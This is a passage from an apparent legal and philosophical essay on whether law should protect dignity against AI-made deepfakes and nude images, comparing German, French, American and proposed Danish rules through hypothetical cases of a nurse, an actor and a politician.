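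But these are examples of people losing their composure, whereas supporters of dignity mean the status that all human beings share equally, and that distinction is enough to answer him. A patient who has a colonoscopy gives up some composure, but the doctor still treats her as someone whose wishes and health matter. If the doctor filmed the examination and showed it at a party, the patient would lose that respect, which she never agreed to give up. Supporters of dignity are defending this respect, and Pinker himself accepts the distinction. In a passage quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *The march of "dignity"* (2012), he writes that what ultimately matters is "respect for the person" and not the outward signs that usually prompt it.

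Macklin is harder to answer, because she can say that the patient at the party simply did not consent to the film. Her critics therefore look for cases in which someone consents but their dignity is still violated. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* gives the example of voluntary slavery. If respecting people meant only respecting their autonomy, someone who freely agreed to become a slave would suffer no violation, a conclusion only some libertarians would accept. The paper adds that Macklin's method could just as easily eliminate rights, which Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx wanted to do without.

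Other cases involve people who have no autonomy to respect. Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, mentions the poor treatment of patients in a permanent vegetative state and the abuse of people with cognitive disabilities who go along with it. Like the nurse who never learns, these patients may not notice what others do to them. Ryan proposes that treating someone with dignity means giving proper weight to the morally relevant facts about them when deciding what to do. She acknowledges that this does not tell us which facts are relevant, and she would look to the established practice of hospitals and courts. That may be enough in medicine, but there is much less established practice on AI-made pictures, and people are arguing about which facts should count.

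A more ordinary comparison also counts against Macklin. Suppose the hospital prints the nurse's photograph in its newsletter without asking her. That is a minor discourtesy, while the nude picture may make her want to leave. She consented to neither, so to explain the difference we also have to mention that the nude picture degrades her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adam Etinson argues more generally that only some wrongs strike us as violations of dignity, and that this is a reason to think they are wrongs of a particular kind.

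These replies defeat the claim that dignity is only autonomy, but they leave the other half of Macklin's formula, "respect for persons", largely unanswered. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, finds that some of her critics were attacking a position she did not hold. But if dignity means respect for persons, Macklin's argument does not support counting only measurable loss. The colleague failed to respect the nurse as a person, whether or not the nurse lost any money, and a legislator who prefers the phrase "respect for persons" to "dignity" can write the same law.

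### Whether judges can apply it

Even if the idea of dignity has content, judges may not be able to apply it consistently. The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden compared decisions from many countries in a 2008 article on dignity and human rights. He found agreement on a small core, roughly that every human being has a worth that others and the state must respect. Beyond that, judges reached conflicting conclusions. In abortion cases, for example, they have relied on dignity both to protect the fetus and to protect the woman's choice. McCrudden thinks the drafters of the early human rights documents used the word partly because they had no shared theory to use instead.

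In *Three Concepts of Dignity in Constitutional Law*, Rao (2011) explains the conflict by separating three ideas that courts tend to conflate. Inherent dignity is the worth that everyone has by being human, and American judges usually protect it by leaving people alone. They relied on it to defend a man who wore a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan. Substantive dignity requires people to live up to some standard, such as modesty or self-control. Dignity as recognition requires others to show respect, and underlies laws against defamation and hate speech.

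Judges who hold these different ideas of dignity could disagree about a deepfake while all writing that they were defending human dignity. Suppose someone uses AI to make a crude video of a mayor in his underwear. A judge who starts from inherent dignity may side with the person who made it, while one who starts from recognition may side with the mayor. A judge with a substantive view might object to the underwear even if the mayor had posted the video himself.

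Supporters often answer that dignity is no vaguer than liberty or equality. Rao rejects this, because American lawyers have long experience with the range of meanings those words can have, while dignity is a relatively new legal term with no settled range. She seems to be right about American courts. Goodyear cites a study that found the word used in many different ways across more than 900 Supreme Court opinions, so frequent use alone has not settled its meaning. The comparison with liberty and equality would work better in a country whose courts had spent decades deciding what dignity requires in particular kinds of cases.

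Judges do not have to apply the bare idea of dignity. Waldron and the philosopher Suzy Killmister both treat specific rights as the way a society spells out what people's status entitles them to, and Killmister warns against trying to derive those rights directly from the word "dignity". Legislators can decide that sexual images made without consent are incompatible with equal standing, and then write a rule about such images. Under the Take It Down Act, for example, a moderator who receives a complaint has to ask what the image shows and whether the person consented, but does not have to decide what dignity means.

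This answer works for harms that legislators have already recognised. It does not help much with new ones, where a court or regulator has only the general principle. The alternative has a similar problem. "Substantial injury" was also vague until the FTC's commissioners explained it with examples, and they still had to leave room for extreme cases.

### Whether it licenses paternalism

The most serious worry is that officials will use dignity against the people it should protect. In the 1990s some French towns banned dwarf-throwing, a bar entertainment in which customers threw a person with dwarfism. Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living this way, challenged the ban and lost in France's highest administrative court in 1995, and later before the UN Human Rights Committee. Rao also mentions that the French government argued for banning the burqa on the basis of Muslim women's dignity, although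 some of them choose to wear it.

A government could use the same reasoning to stop an adult performer from licensing AI-made nude pictures of herself. It could take away the lonely man's chatbot by arguing that a dignified person would look for human company. If dignity belongs to humanity as a whole, no individual can waive it, and an official can always claim to know better than the individual what it requires.

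Supporters who used voluntary slavery to answer Macklin have difficulty here, because they have already said that consent is sometimes not enough. They can avoid this by adopting Darwall's version, in which dignity is a person's standing to make demands of others. The nurse can then demand that her colleague delete the picture, and the performer can license hers, because each decides what others may do with her likeness. Wackenheim would then have kept his job unless the towns had another reason for the ban, such as the risk of injury. Other people may think the choice foolish, as with Gardner's squid tattoo, but that gives them no right to overrule it.

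This answer succeeds against the charge of paternalism, but supporters who adopt it can no longer use voluntary slavery as their example. They also need someone to make demands on behalf of people who cannot make their own, such as young children and Ryan's patients. The law already gives parents and guardians this role in other matters. Adults who can speak for themselves are a harder case when their consent is doubtful because someone pressured them or exploited their loneliness to get it.

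## How German and French law turn dignity into legal claims

German courts have been deciding what dignity requires in particular cases since 1954, so they offer a better test than American courts of whether judges can apply the idea. French courts began a century earlier, and French claimants now have less to prove than German ones. Lawyers in both countries could draw on the much older Roman action for insult, which let people sue even if they had lost no money.

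### The Roman action for insult

The Roman term *iniuria* covered many kinds of wrong. In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, a comparative history of privacy law, Whitman (2004) mentions bodily injury, casting spells, lewd comments to respectable women and disrespect towards one's betters. Early Roman law fixed the penalty for a minor assault at 25 small coins. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of a rich man, Lucius Veratius, who amused himself by slapping people in the street while a slave followed with a purse and paid each victim the 25 coins. The magistrates gave up the fixed sum and had judges assess what each insult deserved.

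Dutch settlers took this law to the Cape, and South African courts still hear the action under its Latin name, *actio iniuriarum*. It protects a person's body, reputation and dignity against deliberate violations. The claimant does not have to show a financial loss, for which there is a separate action. In *O'Keeffe v Argus* (1954), a woman had let a newspaper photograph her with a pistol for a news story, and the picture then appeared in an advertisement for guns. The court held that this could insult her dignity, although the picture was harmless. For claims based on dignity alone, judges generally require that the claimant felt insulted and that a reasonable person would have too. This ties the claim more closely to hurt feelings than Waldron would like.

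German scholars revived the Roman texts in the late nineteenth century. Rudolf von Jhering argued in 1885 that the Romans at first protected only what they could price, and came to protect honour as their sense of it deepened. He thought modern law was developing in the same way, and would come to protect people's names, letters and photographs, and even their access to the telegraph and the tram. On his account, counting only measurable loss is an early stage of legal development. This account suits supporters of dignity, but it does not prove that the change in what courts protect was an improvement.

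### Respect for everyone

Whitman focuses more on whose honour the law protected than on whether the law improved. In the eighteenth century, French and German courts protected the honour of people of high rank and largely ignored everyone else's. He argues that modern continental law is the result of a long revolt against this privilege, which extended the old respect for aristocrats to everyone instead of abolishing it. He calls this "leveling up". Beheading, for example, was a privilege of high-ranking criminals, while common ones were hanged, until the guillotine extended it to everyone. This resembles Waldron's idea of dignity as a high rank that everyone now holds, but Whitman offers it as history, not as a justification.

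He applies the same idea to privacy. He argues that privacy in continental Europe chiefly means control over one's public image, which was originally a concern of people whose names appeared in newspapers, while Americans worry more about officials entering their homes. He presents this as a difference of degree, since both kinds of protection exist in both places.

In an 1867 French case, the concern with public image conflicted with property rights. Alexandre Dumas, the ageing author of *The Three Musketeers*, sued a photographer who was selling pictures of him in amorous poses with the actress Adah Isaacs Menken. The photographer held the copyright, and Dumas admitted in court that he had sold the rights. The Paris appeals court still held that a person could withdraw consent to such pictures, because their publication might make him realise that he "had forgotten to take care for his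 dignity". It ordered the photographer to sell the rights to Dumas.

Consent can be easier to withdraw when a claim rests on dignity than when it rests on property. Someone who sells a horse cannot demand it back the next week because he regrets the sale. Easier withdrawal helps people who agreed under pressure or without thinking, but it also makes agreements less reliable for the people who paid for them.

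The other case closely resembles nudification. The painter Ingres found it hard to draw his society clients without first sketching them nude, which they would not have allowed. So he hired models with similar figures, drew their bodies and added his clients' recognisable heads. After his death, one such drawing of Madame Moitessier came up for sale, and her husband sued. In 1877 the court accepted that the drawing belonged to Ingres's successors, but held that the husband had a right to his wife's image that limited their property rights. The dealer had to sell him the drawing.

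The drawing violated that right whether or not Madame Moitessier had posed for it, so someone who uses an app to make a similar picture of the nurse can hardly defend it by saying that the body is not hers. But the court was protecting a family's honour. It spoke of the respect owed to the home and treated the right as the husband's. A modern court would have to give the right to the woman herself.

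Critics of Whitman's thesis mainly object that it places the origin of modern dignity in the wrong period. Most German lawyers regard the protection of personality as a response to Nazism, and Whitman quotes a textbook that calls it one of the most essential achievements of the post-war years. He replies that the Nazis also claimed to protect it. In the early 1940s, a standard commentary on the German Civil Code stated that every "Volk-comrade", meaning a racially acceptable German, should have a general right of personality. Whitman concludes that Germans who took pride in their dignity in the 1950s had learned to take pride in their honour twenty years earlier.

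This is good evidence that the legal idea existed before 1945, but weaker evidence about what it meant. The Nazi right depended on race and on service to the community, and Whitman himself stresses that the regime paired honour for some with dishonour for others. A right that people hold simply by being human cannot be given to some and denied to others. His history explains well why continental lawyers care so much about images and reputations, but the post-war constitution better explains why German courts could enforce the right for everyone.

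Sceptics also object that this is a law for celebrities. Whitman concedes that the leading cases involve famous people such as Princess Soraya of Iran, Princess Caroline of Monaco and Prince Ernst August of Hanover. He answers that the same law now covers consumer data, privacy at work and the treatment of prisoners, so it also affects people who are not famous.

### How German courts built a right of personality

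The German Civil Code, in force since 1900, let people claim damages for injuries to life, body, health and freedom, and also protected their names. It did not include a general right of personality, and it allowed compensation for non-financial harm only in a few listed cases. In 1907, after a scandal over photographs of the statesman Otto von Bismarck on his deathbed, parliament passed a statute that generally requires a person's consent before anyone distributes their picture. The highest civil court of the time refused to extend these protections further.

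Its successor, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), did so in the reader's letter case of 1954. A newspaper had criticised a new bank founded by Hjalmar Schacht, once Hitler's economics minister. Schacht's lawyer wrote to demand a correction. The newspaper cut the letter and printed it among its readers' letters, as if the lawyer were a reader giving his own opinion of Schacht. Nobody had insulted the lawyer or revealed a secret, and he had lost no money.

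The court held that the newspaper had violated his general right of personality by presenting him to the public in a way he had not chosen. It derived this right from Articles 1 and 2 of the 1949 constitution, which protect human dignity and the free development of personality, and gave it the same protection in civil law as life and property. The newspaper had to print a correction.

German courts took longer to award money for injuries to dignity, because the Civil Code seemed to rule it out. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice decided the case of a brewery owner and amateur show jumper whose photograph had appeared on posters for a sexual tonic. A lower court had awarded him the fee he could have charged for the picture. The Federal Court of Justice rejected that reasoning, because it implied that he would have agreed to the advertisement for enough money, but it upheld an award of 10,000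 marks for the non-financial harm. It compared his injury to the loss of physical freedom, for which the code did allow such payments.

In 1961 the court limited these awards to serious violations. The case concerned a law professor whom a tonic advertisement had presented as an authority on ginseng. In *Geldentschädigungen im Presse- und Äußerungsrecht*, a study of money compensation in German press law, Burghoff (2025) recounts that attempts to write the claim into a statute failed, and that many lawyers had moral as well as technical doubts about it. The claim therefore rested entirely on judges' decisions, even though Germany's code appeared to exclude it.

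The Federal Constitutional Court's Soraya decision of 1973 settled whether judges could do this. A magazine had published an invented interview with the former wife of the Shah of Iran, and the civil courts had awarded her 15,000 marks. The publisher complained that the judges had taken over parliament's role and endangered the free press. The constitutional court answered that judges need not follow the letter of an old code and may develop the law creatively, as long as they work with principles already in the legal system. It did not think awards on this scale threatened the existence of the press.

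### When a German court awards money

A claimant can receive monetary compensation as well as an injunction only if the intrusion is serious and cannot be satisfactorily remedied in any other way.

Judges decide whether an intrusion is serious based on its significance and reach, its motive, and how much the person responsible was at fault. Burghoff adds that the standard changes with social values and the media. In *Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Verwendung einer Internet-Domain* (2021), LG Coburg, a regional court in Bavaria, explained that the objective gravity of the violation matters more than how hurt the victim feels. Courts usually look for a severe intrusion into intimate or private life, a grave falsehood, or serious public defamation.

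That case shows how strictly a court can apply the condition. A man had set up a website under his former wife's name, with a text that appeared to be her own account of the marriage and a photograph of her from behind, nearly undressed. The photograph did not show her face, but the court held that people who knew her could identify her from the text and the name of the site. It ordered him to give up the site and not to publish the picture again, but refused her the €2,000 she had asked for. The judges reasoned that she was wearing a thong, as models do in ordinary advertising leaflets, and that hardly anyone outside the family's circle would be interested in the site.

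The argument that few people saw the site is unconvincing, because those who did were probably the ones whose respect she needed, such as friends and her children. The nurse in case A would face the same argument, since only members of a ward's group chat saw her picture, but she has to work with those people every day. The nurse's case is otherwise stronger, because the picture appears to show her fully naked, and Burghoff puts the publication of nude photographs first among the serious intrusions into intimate life.

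To meet the other condition, the nurse would have to show that an injunction or a correction would not be enough. Burghoff discusses several reasons why courts may accept this. A correction can draw new attention to the victim or come long after interest in the story has faded, and it cannot restore the anonymity of someone who was previously unknown. An injunction only prevents the next publication. In case A, a correction would be pointless because her colleagues already know that the picture is fake. She would still be wise to act quickly, since a German court may refuse money to a claimant who was slow to defend herself when an injunction was available.

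The money is meant to compensate victims and give them satisfaction. In a 1994 case about another invented interview, with Caroline of Monaco, the Federal Court of Justice added that awards against media companies that deliberately exploit someone's personality for profit must be a real deterrent. The company's profit can therefore raise the award, but the court refused to make the company hand over all of it.

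German judges have not found a reliable way to set the amount. They have no table of awards like the one for physical injuries, and Burghoff quotes one commentator's complaint that courts mix pain, commerce, deterrence and compensation to arrive at a sum. One court awarded Joachim Löw, the former coach of the national football team, €220,000 over a series of magazine articles about his love life. Princess Madeleine of Sweden received a record €400,000, but for 86 separate publications, or about €4,650 each. Burghoff also discusses whether courts favour celebrities over other people.

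An insurer would find these figures hard to use, as people who want to count only measurable loss would expect. But Burghoff estimates that courts have made about 1,000 decisions on whether to award money compensation, and he uses them to group violations and propose a guide figure for each group. This suggests that awards are unpredictable partly because of how courts have reported and compared them, which courts could improve while keeping dignity as the basis.

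### The French shortcut

French law requires less of claimants. Until 1970, someone whose privacy a newspaper had violated generally relied on the ordinary law of civil wrongs, which requires a fault, a loss and a causal link between them. That year, Parliament added a new Article 9 to the Civil Code, which states that everyone has the right to respect for their private life. It also lets judges order seizures and other measures to stop an intrusion into intimate life, and in urgent cases they can do so through a quick interim procedure.

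In 1996 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that proving a violation of privacy is enough to give a right to compensation. The claimant does not have to prove fault or a separate loss, and French law, unlike German law, sets no threshold of seriousness. In 2000 the court added that violating someone's right to their own image is a distinct harm and that they can claim separate compensation for it.

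A French court would probably have awarded the woman in the Coburg case some money, though possibly very little. A judge who infers that there was harm must still decide how much, and may award only a token sum if the claimant brings no evidence about the audience or the effects on her.

Both systems offer remedies to people who have lost no money, but they treat minor violations differently. German judges may refuse compensation and still grant an injunction, while French judges can award a small sum to acknowledge the wrong. If millions of people could each show a slight violation by the same AI product, the French rule would produce far more successful claims for money, and the total awarded would depend heavily on what judges considered a small sum.

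### Two sides of the same right

German law protects a person's image and name partly to protect dignity and partly because they can be worth money. The Federal Court of Justice set out the consequences in its Marlene Dietrich decision of 1999. The film star had died in 1992. The producer of a musical about her life had allowed a car maker to use her name for a special edition, and Dietrich's daughter and sole heir sued.

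The court held that the financial side of the right of personality can be inherited, according to lecture notes from the Universität Greifswald. The daughter could therefore claim damages for a commercial use that only she was entitled to permit. The dead also keep some non-financial protection of their dignity, but this does not become an asset for their heirs.

The case of Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, shows that the difference can decide whether an heir receives anything. In 2017 a court in Cologne awarded him €1 million in money compensation because a book had attributed false quotations to him. Kohl died during the appeal, and Burghoff recounts that his widow lost the entire claim. An heir can generally inherit money compensation only once the judgment is final, since a dead person cannot receive satisfaction. If a company had used Kohl's face to sell cars, his heirs would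 have inherited his right to a fee, as they would a debt owed to him.

The usual remedy on the financial side is the notional licence fee, set at what the user would have had to pay for permission. The actor in case C has a straightforward claim to one, because the agency used his voice to advertise. The court has abandoned its view in the show jumper's case, and since 2006 even someone who would have refused any offer has been able to demand the fee.

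The nurse's picture was a joke rather than an advertisement, so she has to rely on the non-financial side, which belongs to the core of personality that the constitution protects. The financial side rests only on ordinary law, so parliament is presumably freer to change it.

### The flyer in Leipzig

A recent case, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VI ZR 426/24* (2025), tested both sides of the right together. It concerned a member of the German parliament for Die Linke, a left-wing party, who had registered a demonstration against high energy and food prices in front of the Leipzig opera house on 5 September 2022. Freie Sachsen, a small party that the state's domestic intelligence agency describes as right-wing extremist, registered its own demonstration for the same time and square.

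The party advertised the event on the messaging service Telegram under the headline "March separately, strike together!" The flyer listed six people by name, with their parties or magazines, and the politician came second. He found the flyer the next day and obtained an interim injunction the day after that. The party then deleted the flyer. He also demanded €10,000, because the flyer made him look like an ally of the far right.

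The regional court in Leipzig awarded him the full sum. The appeal court in Dresden agreed that the flyer falsely portrayed him as working with the party and damaged his reputation, but it reversed the award because it did not think the violation was serious enough to justify money. The flyer suggested only that he had put up with the party's support, not that he had sought it. He said 65,100 people had seen it, but it had been online for only a few days, and most of the channel's readers were probably the party's own followers.

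The Federal Court of Justice also refused him money, but for a different reason. It asked what the flyer said in the first place. A court must answer this from the point of view of a fair and sensible average reader who considers the whole context. What the party meant, and how the politician took it, are not decisive. The judges found that such readers could understand the flyer in two ways:

- Some would think that the six people had planned a joint demonstration. The names looked like a list of speakers, and the text said that different political camps would take to the streets "together".
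- Others would think that separate groups were protesting for the same goal. The headline spoke of marching separately, another line referred to several rallies, and an alliance between these people seemed very unlikely.

On the first reading, the flyer violates the politician's right of personality. On the second, it only reports, correctly, that he and the far right would demonstrate against energy prices at the same time and place. The court held that such a report does not even affect his reputation.

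The reading a court uses depends on what the claimant wants. For an injunction, one plausible reading that violates his rights is generally enough. To award money or order a retraction or correction, the court must choose the reading more favourable to the speaker. The politician's claim for money therefore failed before the judges had to consider whether the violation was serious.

The difference exists to protect freedom of expression. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in 2005 that an injunction concerns only what the speaker says next, and he can avoid it by expressing himself more clearly. A payment punishes him for what he has already said. If speakers had to pay whenever a court found a damaging meaning in their words, many would avoid saying anything that someone could misunderstand.

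This rule is sensible for careless speakers, but it also protects those who mislead on purpose. A party can write a flyer that most readers will take as announcing an alliance, leave room for an innocent reading, and delete the flyer when the injunction arrives. By then tens of thousands of people may have seen it, and the party owes the victim no compensation for the damage to his reputation. Someone who makes a misleading AI picture of a politician could use the same method. The rule would matter less in case A, where the picture degrades the nurse whether or not anyone thinks it is real.

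Judges can also disagree about whether a text is ambiguous. The appeal court thought the average reader would inevitably conclude that the politician had accepted the far right's support. The Federal Court of Justice replaced this reading with its own, which it has full power to do. Bundesgerichtshof (2026) cites the flyer judgment on this point.

The politician also sought money on two other grounds. One was EU data protection law, which failed because the court classed the flyer as journalism. The other was a notional licence fee for the use of his name. In the lower courts he had combined this with his claim for money compensation, and at the final hearing he had to rank the two. The Bundesgerichtshof treated them as separate claims with their own conditions, because money compensation makes up for non-material damage and a licence fee for financial damage. Losing the claim for money compensation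 therefore did not decide the claim for a licence fee.

The fee requires a commercial use, again judged from the average reader's point of view. The typical case is an advertisement that uses someone's name to draw attention to a product. The politician argued that the party stood to profit from his name, because German parties receive public money for each vote. He also noted that the party's Telegram channel linked to its merchandise shop. The court answered that the flyer served a political purpose and that no ordinary reader would connect the people named in it with the shop. The politician would have had a much better claim if the party had sold T-shirts with his name on them.

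## The case for a property right in one's own likeness

The Leipzig politician lost his claim for a licence fee because nobody was using his name to sell anything. Harvey Jacque didn't have to show commercial use of his field, because he owned it. Supporters of a property right in one's likeness want to give people the same power over their faces and voices.

A property right in one's likeness helps most against people with whom one has no contract. A contract binds only the people who signed it, so if the actor in case C records an audiobook and an advertising agency clones his voice from it, his contract with the publisher gives him no claim against the agency. If he owned his voice, he would have a claim, because an owner can enforce his right against anyone. The German right of personality can also be enforced against anyone, but in countries without one, property is the most familiar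 way to get that protection. An owner also does not have to prove distress, so the nurse could sue over a picture that never upset her.

The other advantages are financial. A court can look up what voice actors charge, which is easier than guessing what a humiliation is worth. The actor can license his voice to an audiobook publisher for a year and refuse to license it to any political party. His heirs can inherit the right, whereas a claim for hurt feelings often ends when the person dies.

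An owner need not prove a loss to enforce a property right, although critics sometimes assume otherwise because property has a price. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed showed why in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), which describes different ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, nobody may take the thing until the owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it and pay what a court thinks it is worth. If a right is inalienable, its holder cannot sell it at all.

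Only the liability rule requires a court to put a monetary value on the harm. Under a property rule, the owner sets the price and may refuse every offer, so a judge can order the taker to stop without measuring the harm. If a liability rule protected the nurse's face, her colleague could in effect buy the nude picture at a price set by the court. That price might be close to nothing, since no advertiser would pay much for an unknown nurse's likeness.

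### How an American right to privacy became a commercial asset

American lawyers first argued from dignity. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, a future Supreme Court justice, published *The Right to Privacy* in the *Harvard Law Review*. Eastman had recently released the portable Kodak camera, and newspapers could show a stranger's snapshot to a whole city. Goodyear (2026), in *Kodak to Deepfakes*, quotes their view that such intrusions could cause mental pain "far greater than could be inflicted by mere bodily injury".

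Warren and Brandeis considered the property argument and rejected it. Judges had long stopped people from publishing other people's private letters, usually on the ground that the letters were the writer's property. Warren and Brandeis imagined a man who mentions in a letter that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. The law would stop a stranger from publishing that fact even in different words, so it could not be protecting the man's literary effort. They concluded that judges were applying "not the principle of private property, but that of an inviolate personality".

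In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a milling company had printed on thousands of flour advertisements without asking her. She had complained of humiliation, not of a lost fee. The decision was so unpopular that the state's legislators banned the use of a person's portrait without consent the next year, but only for advertising and trade. The nurse in case A would have had no claim under that statute.

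The commercial side became dominant with *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). Haelan, a chewing gum company, had paid baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs, and its rival Topps had then signed some of the same players. Topps argued that the players had only a right to privacy, which protects feelings and can't be transferred, so Haelan had bought no more than their promise not to sue it. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank observed that famous people are seldom hurt by seeing their pictures in print, but would feel deprived if they stopped getting paid for them. He held that the players also had a right in the publicity value of their photographs, which they could grant exclusively to one company, and said it might be called a "right of publicity".

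The right of publicity entered American law in Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum (1953) as a right that one gum company could enforce against another. The ballplayers whose photographs were in dispute were not parties to the case. This is a strange beginning for a right that people now recommend to victims of nudification.

The Supreme Court has considered the right of publicity only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, asked a television station not to film his act at a county fair in Ohio, but it broadcast his entire 15-second flight. The court held that the constitution's protection of free speech did not stop him from claiming damages. It compared his right to patents and copyright, which let people profit from their work, and thought it had little to do with feelings or reputation. Goodyear describes how courts then came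 to treat the right mainly as intellectual property.

*Zacchini* is weak support for treating every likeness as property. Zacchini had developed an act and was paid to perform it, so the comparison with copyright was natural. The nurse did not develop her likeness through work, and she has never wanted an audience for it.

### Using the property label against platforms

Anyone who wants to get a deepfake off the internet has to deal with the platform as well as the person who posted it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. The nurse could sue her colleague for inflicting emotional distress. But if he had also posted the picture on a social network, she could not sue the network on that ground, even if it had ignored her complaints.

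Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but the usual kinds do little to help her. The copyright in a photograph generally belongs to the photographer, and hardly anyone has a trade mark in their own likeness. The actor Matthew McConaughey has one, but it covers a particular clip of him saying "Alright, alright, alright".

Goodyear would use the right of publicity to get through this gap. He asks courts to accept the common description of the right as intellectual property, so that Section 230 no longer blocks claims under it. He also wants them to drop the commercial-use requirement, so that the right again covers the injuries that worried Warren and Brandeis. A victim could then send a notice to the platform, which would have to remove the deepfake or risk liability. The person who posted it could object in a counter-notice, as with copyright, and courts would weigh the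 victim's right against free speech.

The Take It Down Act already makes platforms remove intimate images, but Goodyear points out that it does not cover a faked recording of a teacher shouting racist slurs, and that only the government can enforce the removal duty. Under his proposal, victims could sue platforms themselves, and Congress would not have to pass a new law.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers the right of publicity. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, read the exception as limited to federal intellectual property. The right of publicity is state law, so platforms there keep their immunity from claims under it. The judges reasoned that state laws differ widely and that exposing websites to all of them would defeat the purpose of Section 230.

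The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, reached the opposite conclusion in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, found a security camera picture of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The court noted that the exception refers to "any law" on intellectual property, which naturally includes state law, and let her claim go ahead.

Hepp relied on the Pennsylvania statute that protects only likenesses with commercial value, and that value was central to the court's reasons for calling her right intellectual property. This is a problem for Goodyear because, if courts drop the commercial requirement, the right looks less like the one the Third Circuit examined and more like the privacy claims that Section 230 blocks. He can answer that land is still property when nobody wants to buy it, but a judge who dislikes the result could easily distinguish *Hepp*.

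The nurse's difficulties also depend on where she sues. Goodyear praises California for a version of the right that requires only that the person using the likeness gain some "advantage", commercial or not. He thinks people who make deepfakes nearly always gain something from their choice of victim, if only revenge or amusement, so the nurse could probably meet this test. But in California's federal courts she could use the right only against her colleague, because the Ninth Circuit protects the platform. In Pennsylvania's federal courts, the exception is wide enough to allow a claim against the platform, but the state's statute excludes her. Goodyear concedes that his solution depends on several contested points, and no federal appeals court has yet accepted both halves of it.

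### Denmark's section 73a

Danish politicians have also turned to intellectual property to get platforms to act. On 26 June 2025, the three governing parties and six others agreed to add two rights to the Copyright Act. The agreement, published by Kulturministeriet, the culture ministry, covers imitations of anyone's personal characteristics and of artists' performances. The ministry described the aim as a "right to one's own body and voice", according to The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025).

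Foreign commentators sometimes treat the Danish proposal as existing law. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) calls it "Denmark's New Deepfake Law" and gives its expected starting date as 31 March 2026, the date in the ministry's first draft, the *Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025). A later version, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, moved the date to 1 July. No law was in place by either date. In June, the EU advice service IP Helpdesk still described the text as a draft in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

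The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in parliament only on 8 October 2026. She hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The press does not seem to have reported a final vote by early December, so section 73a was apparently still a proposal then. The details below come from the second draft, and some may differ from the October bill.

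Section 73a would forbid anyone to publicly share a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of moving, without that person's consent. "Realistic" means that people could confuse the imitation with the real person. The ministry explains that neon green skin and pink eyes would probably prevent confusion, but small fangs or elf ears might not. The ban would usually not cover an image clearly labelled as artificial. Making an imitation, or showing it at a private party, would remain legal under this section.

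The publisher would have to prove consent, and carelessness would be no excuse. The person imitated would not have to show that the imitation damaged their reputation. A fake of a politician giving an excellent speech would break the rule just as a humiliating one would, as long as viewers could mistake it for real.

Compensation is less certain. The ministry plans no fines or prison sentences under section 73a and leaves compensation to the civil courts. The draft extends the Copyright Act's rule on damages to the new right for performers but not to section 73a. Ordinary people could therefore get a court to order removal under the Act, but would have to base a claim for money on general Danish law. Danish courts can already award compensation for non-material damage when someone unlawfully publishes a picture, depending on the circumstances. Compensation wouldn't depend on a damaged reputation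 under the draft, but it isn't guaranteed.

The actor in case C would have a strong claim, because the draft covers distinctive voices and Danish law already forbids the commercial use of a person's image without consent. The nurse's claim might fail, because her colleagues know that the picture is fake, so there may be no confusion, and a ward's group chat may not count as the public. Danish law deals best with nudification through its criminal code, which does not rest on property rights and would serve the nurse better. The code punishes people who improperly manipulate someone's picture into sexual material and share it, or who merely produce such material. That offence could even apply to the picture that its maker looked at once and deleted.

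The ban exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of those in power, but the exemption does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports the same exemption and limit in the October bill. Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", so some satire might lose its protection. A member of parliament raised this concern with the minister in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*.

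Somebody turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that a satire label at the end would not have made it feel less intrusive. She accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

### Why put a face in the Copyright Act?

The ministry gives two reasons for its choice of statute: the new right is closely related to the one for performers, and the Copyright Act already governs much of the material from which people make imitations. The main purpose, however, is to get platforms to remove content. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, points out that under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user who reports illegal content has to explain why it is illegal. This is easier for a user who can cite a specific ban. Danish ministers and Goodyear both chose the label largely for its effect on platforms,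 not because they think a face is like a creative work.

In *Copyright or personality rights?*, the copyright scholars Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) object that a face or voice is a quality of the person, not something anyone achieved. They argue that copyright protects works someone has created through free choices, and that performers and record producers get related rights because they too contribute something. They add that the two areas of law have different purposes, since copyright rewards people for producing culture while personality rights protect dignity.

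The purpose of a right affects how judges read its limits. Under international copyright rules, one test for an exception is whether the use interferes with the owner's normal commercial exploitation of the work. The nurse had no plans to exploit nude pictures of herself, so under this test her colleague interferes with nothing, which is absurd. Legislators who simply extended copyright to faces would create this problem. The Danish drafters largely avoided it by giving section 73a its own satire exception, based on the human right to free expression.

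The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz has a more practical worry: a law meant to stop deepfakes could create a market in them, because copyright exists so that people can share and sell things under licence. A Danish member of parliament put this worry to the minister in a written question published by Folketinget (2025). Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro share it and recommend Spain's 1982 statute on honour, privacy and one's own image, which already gives people a civil claim.

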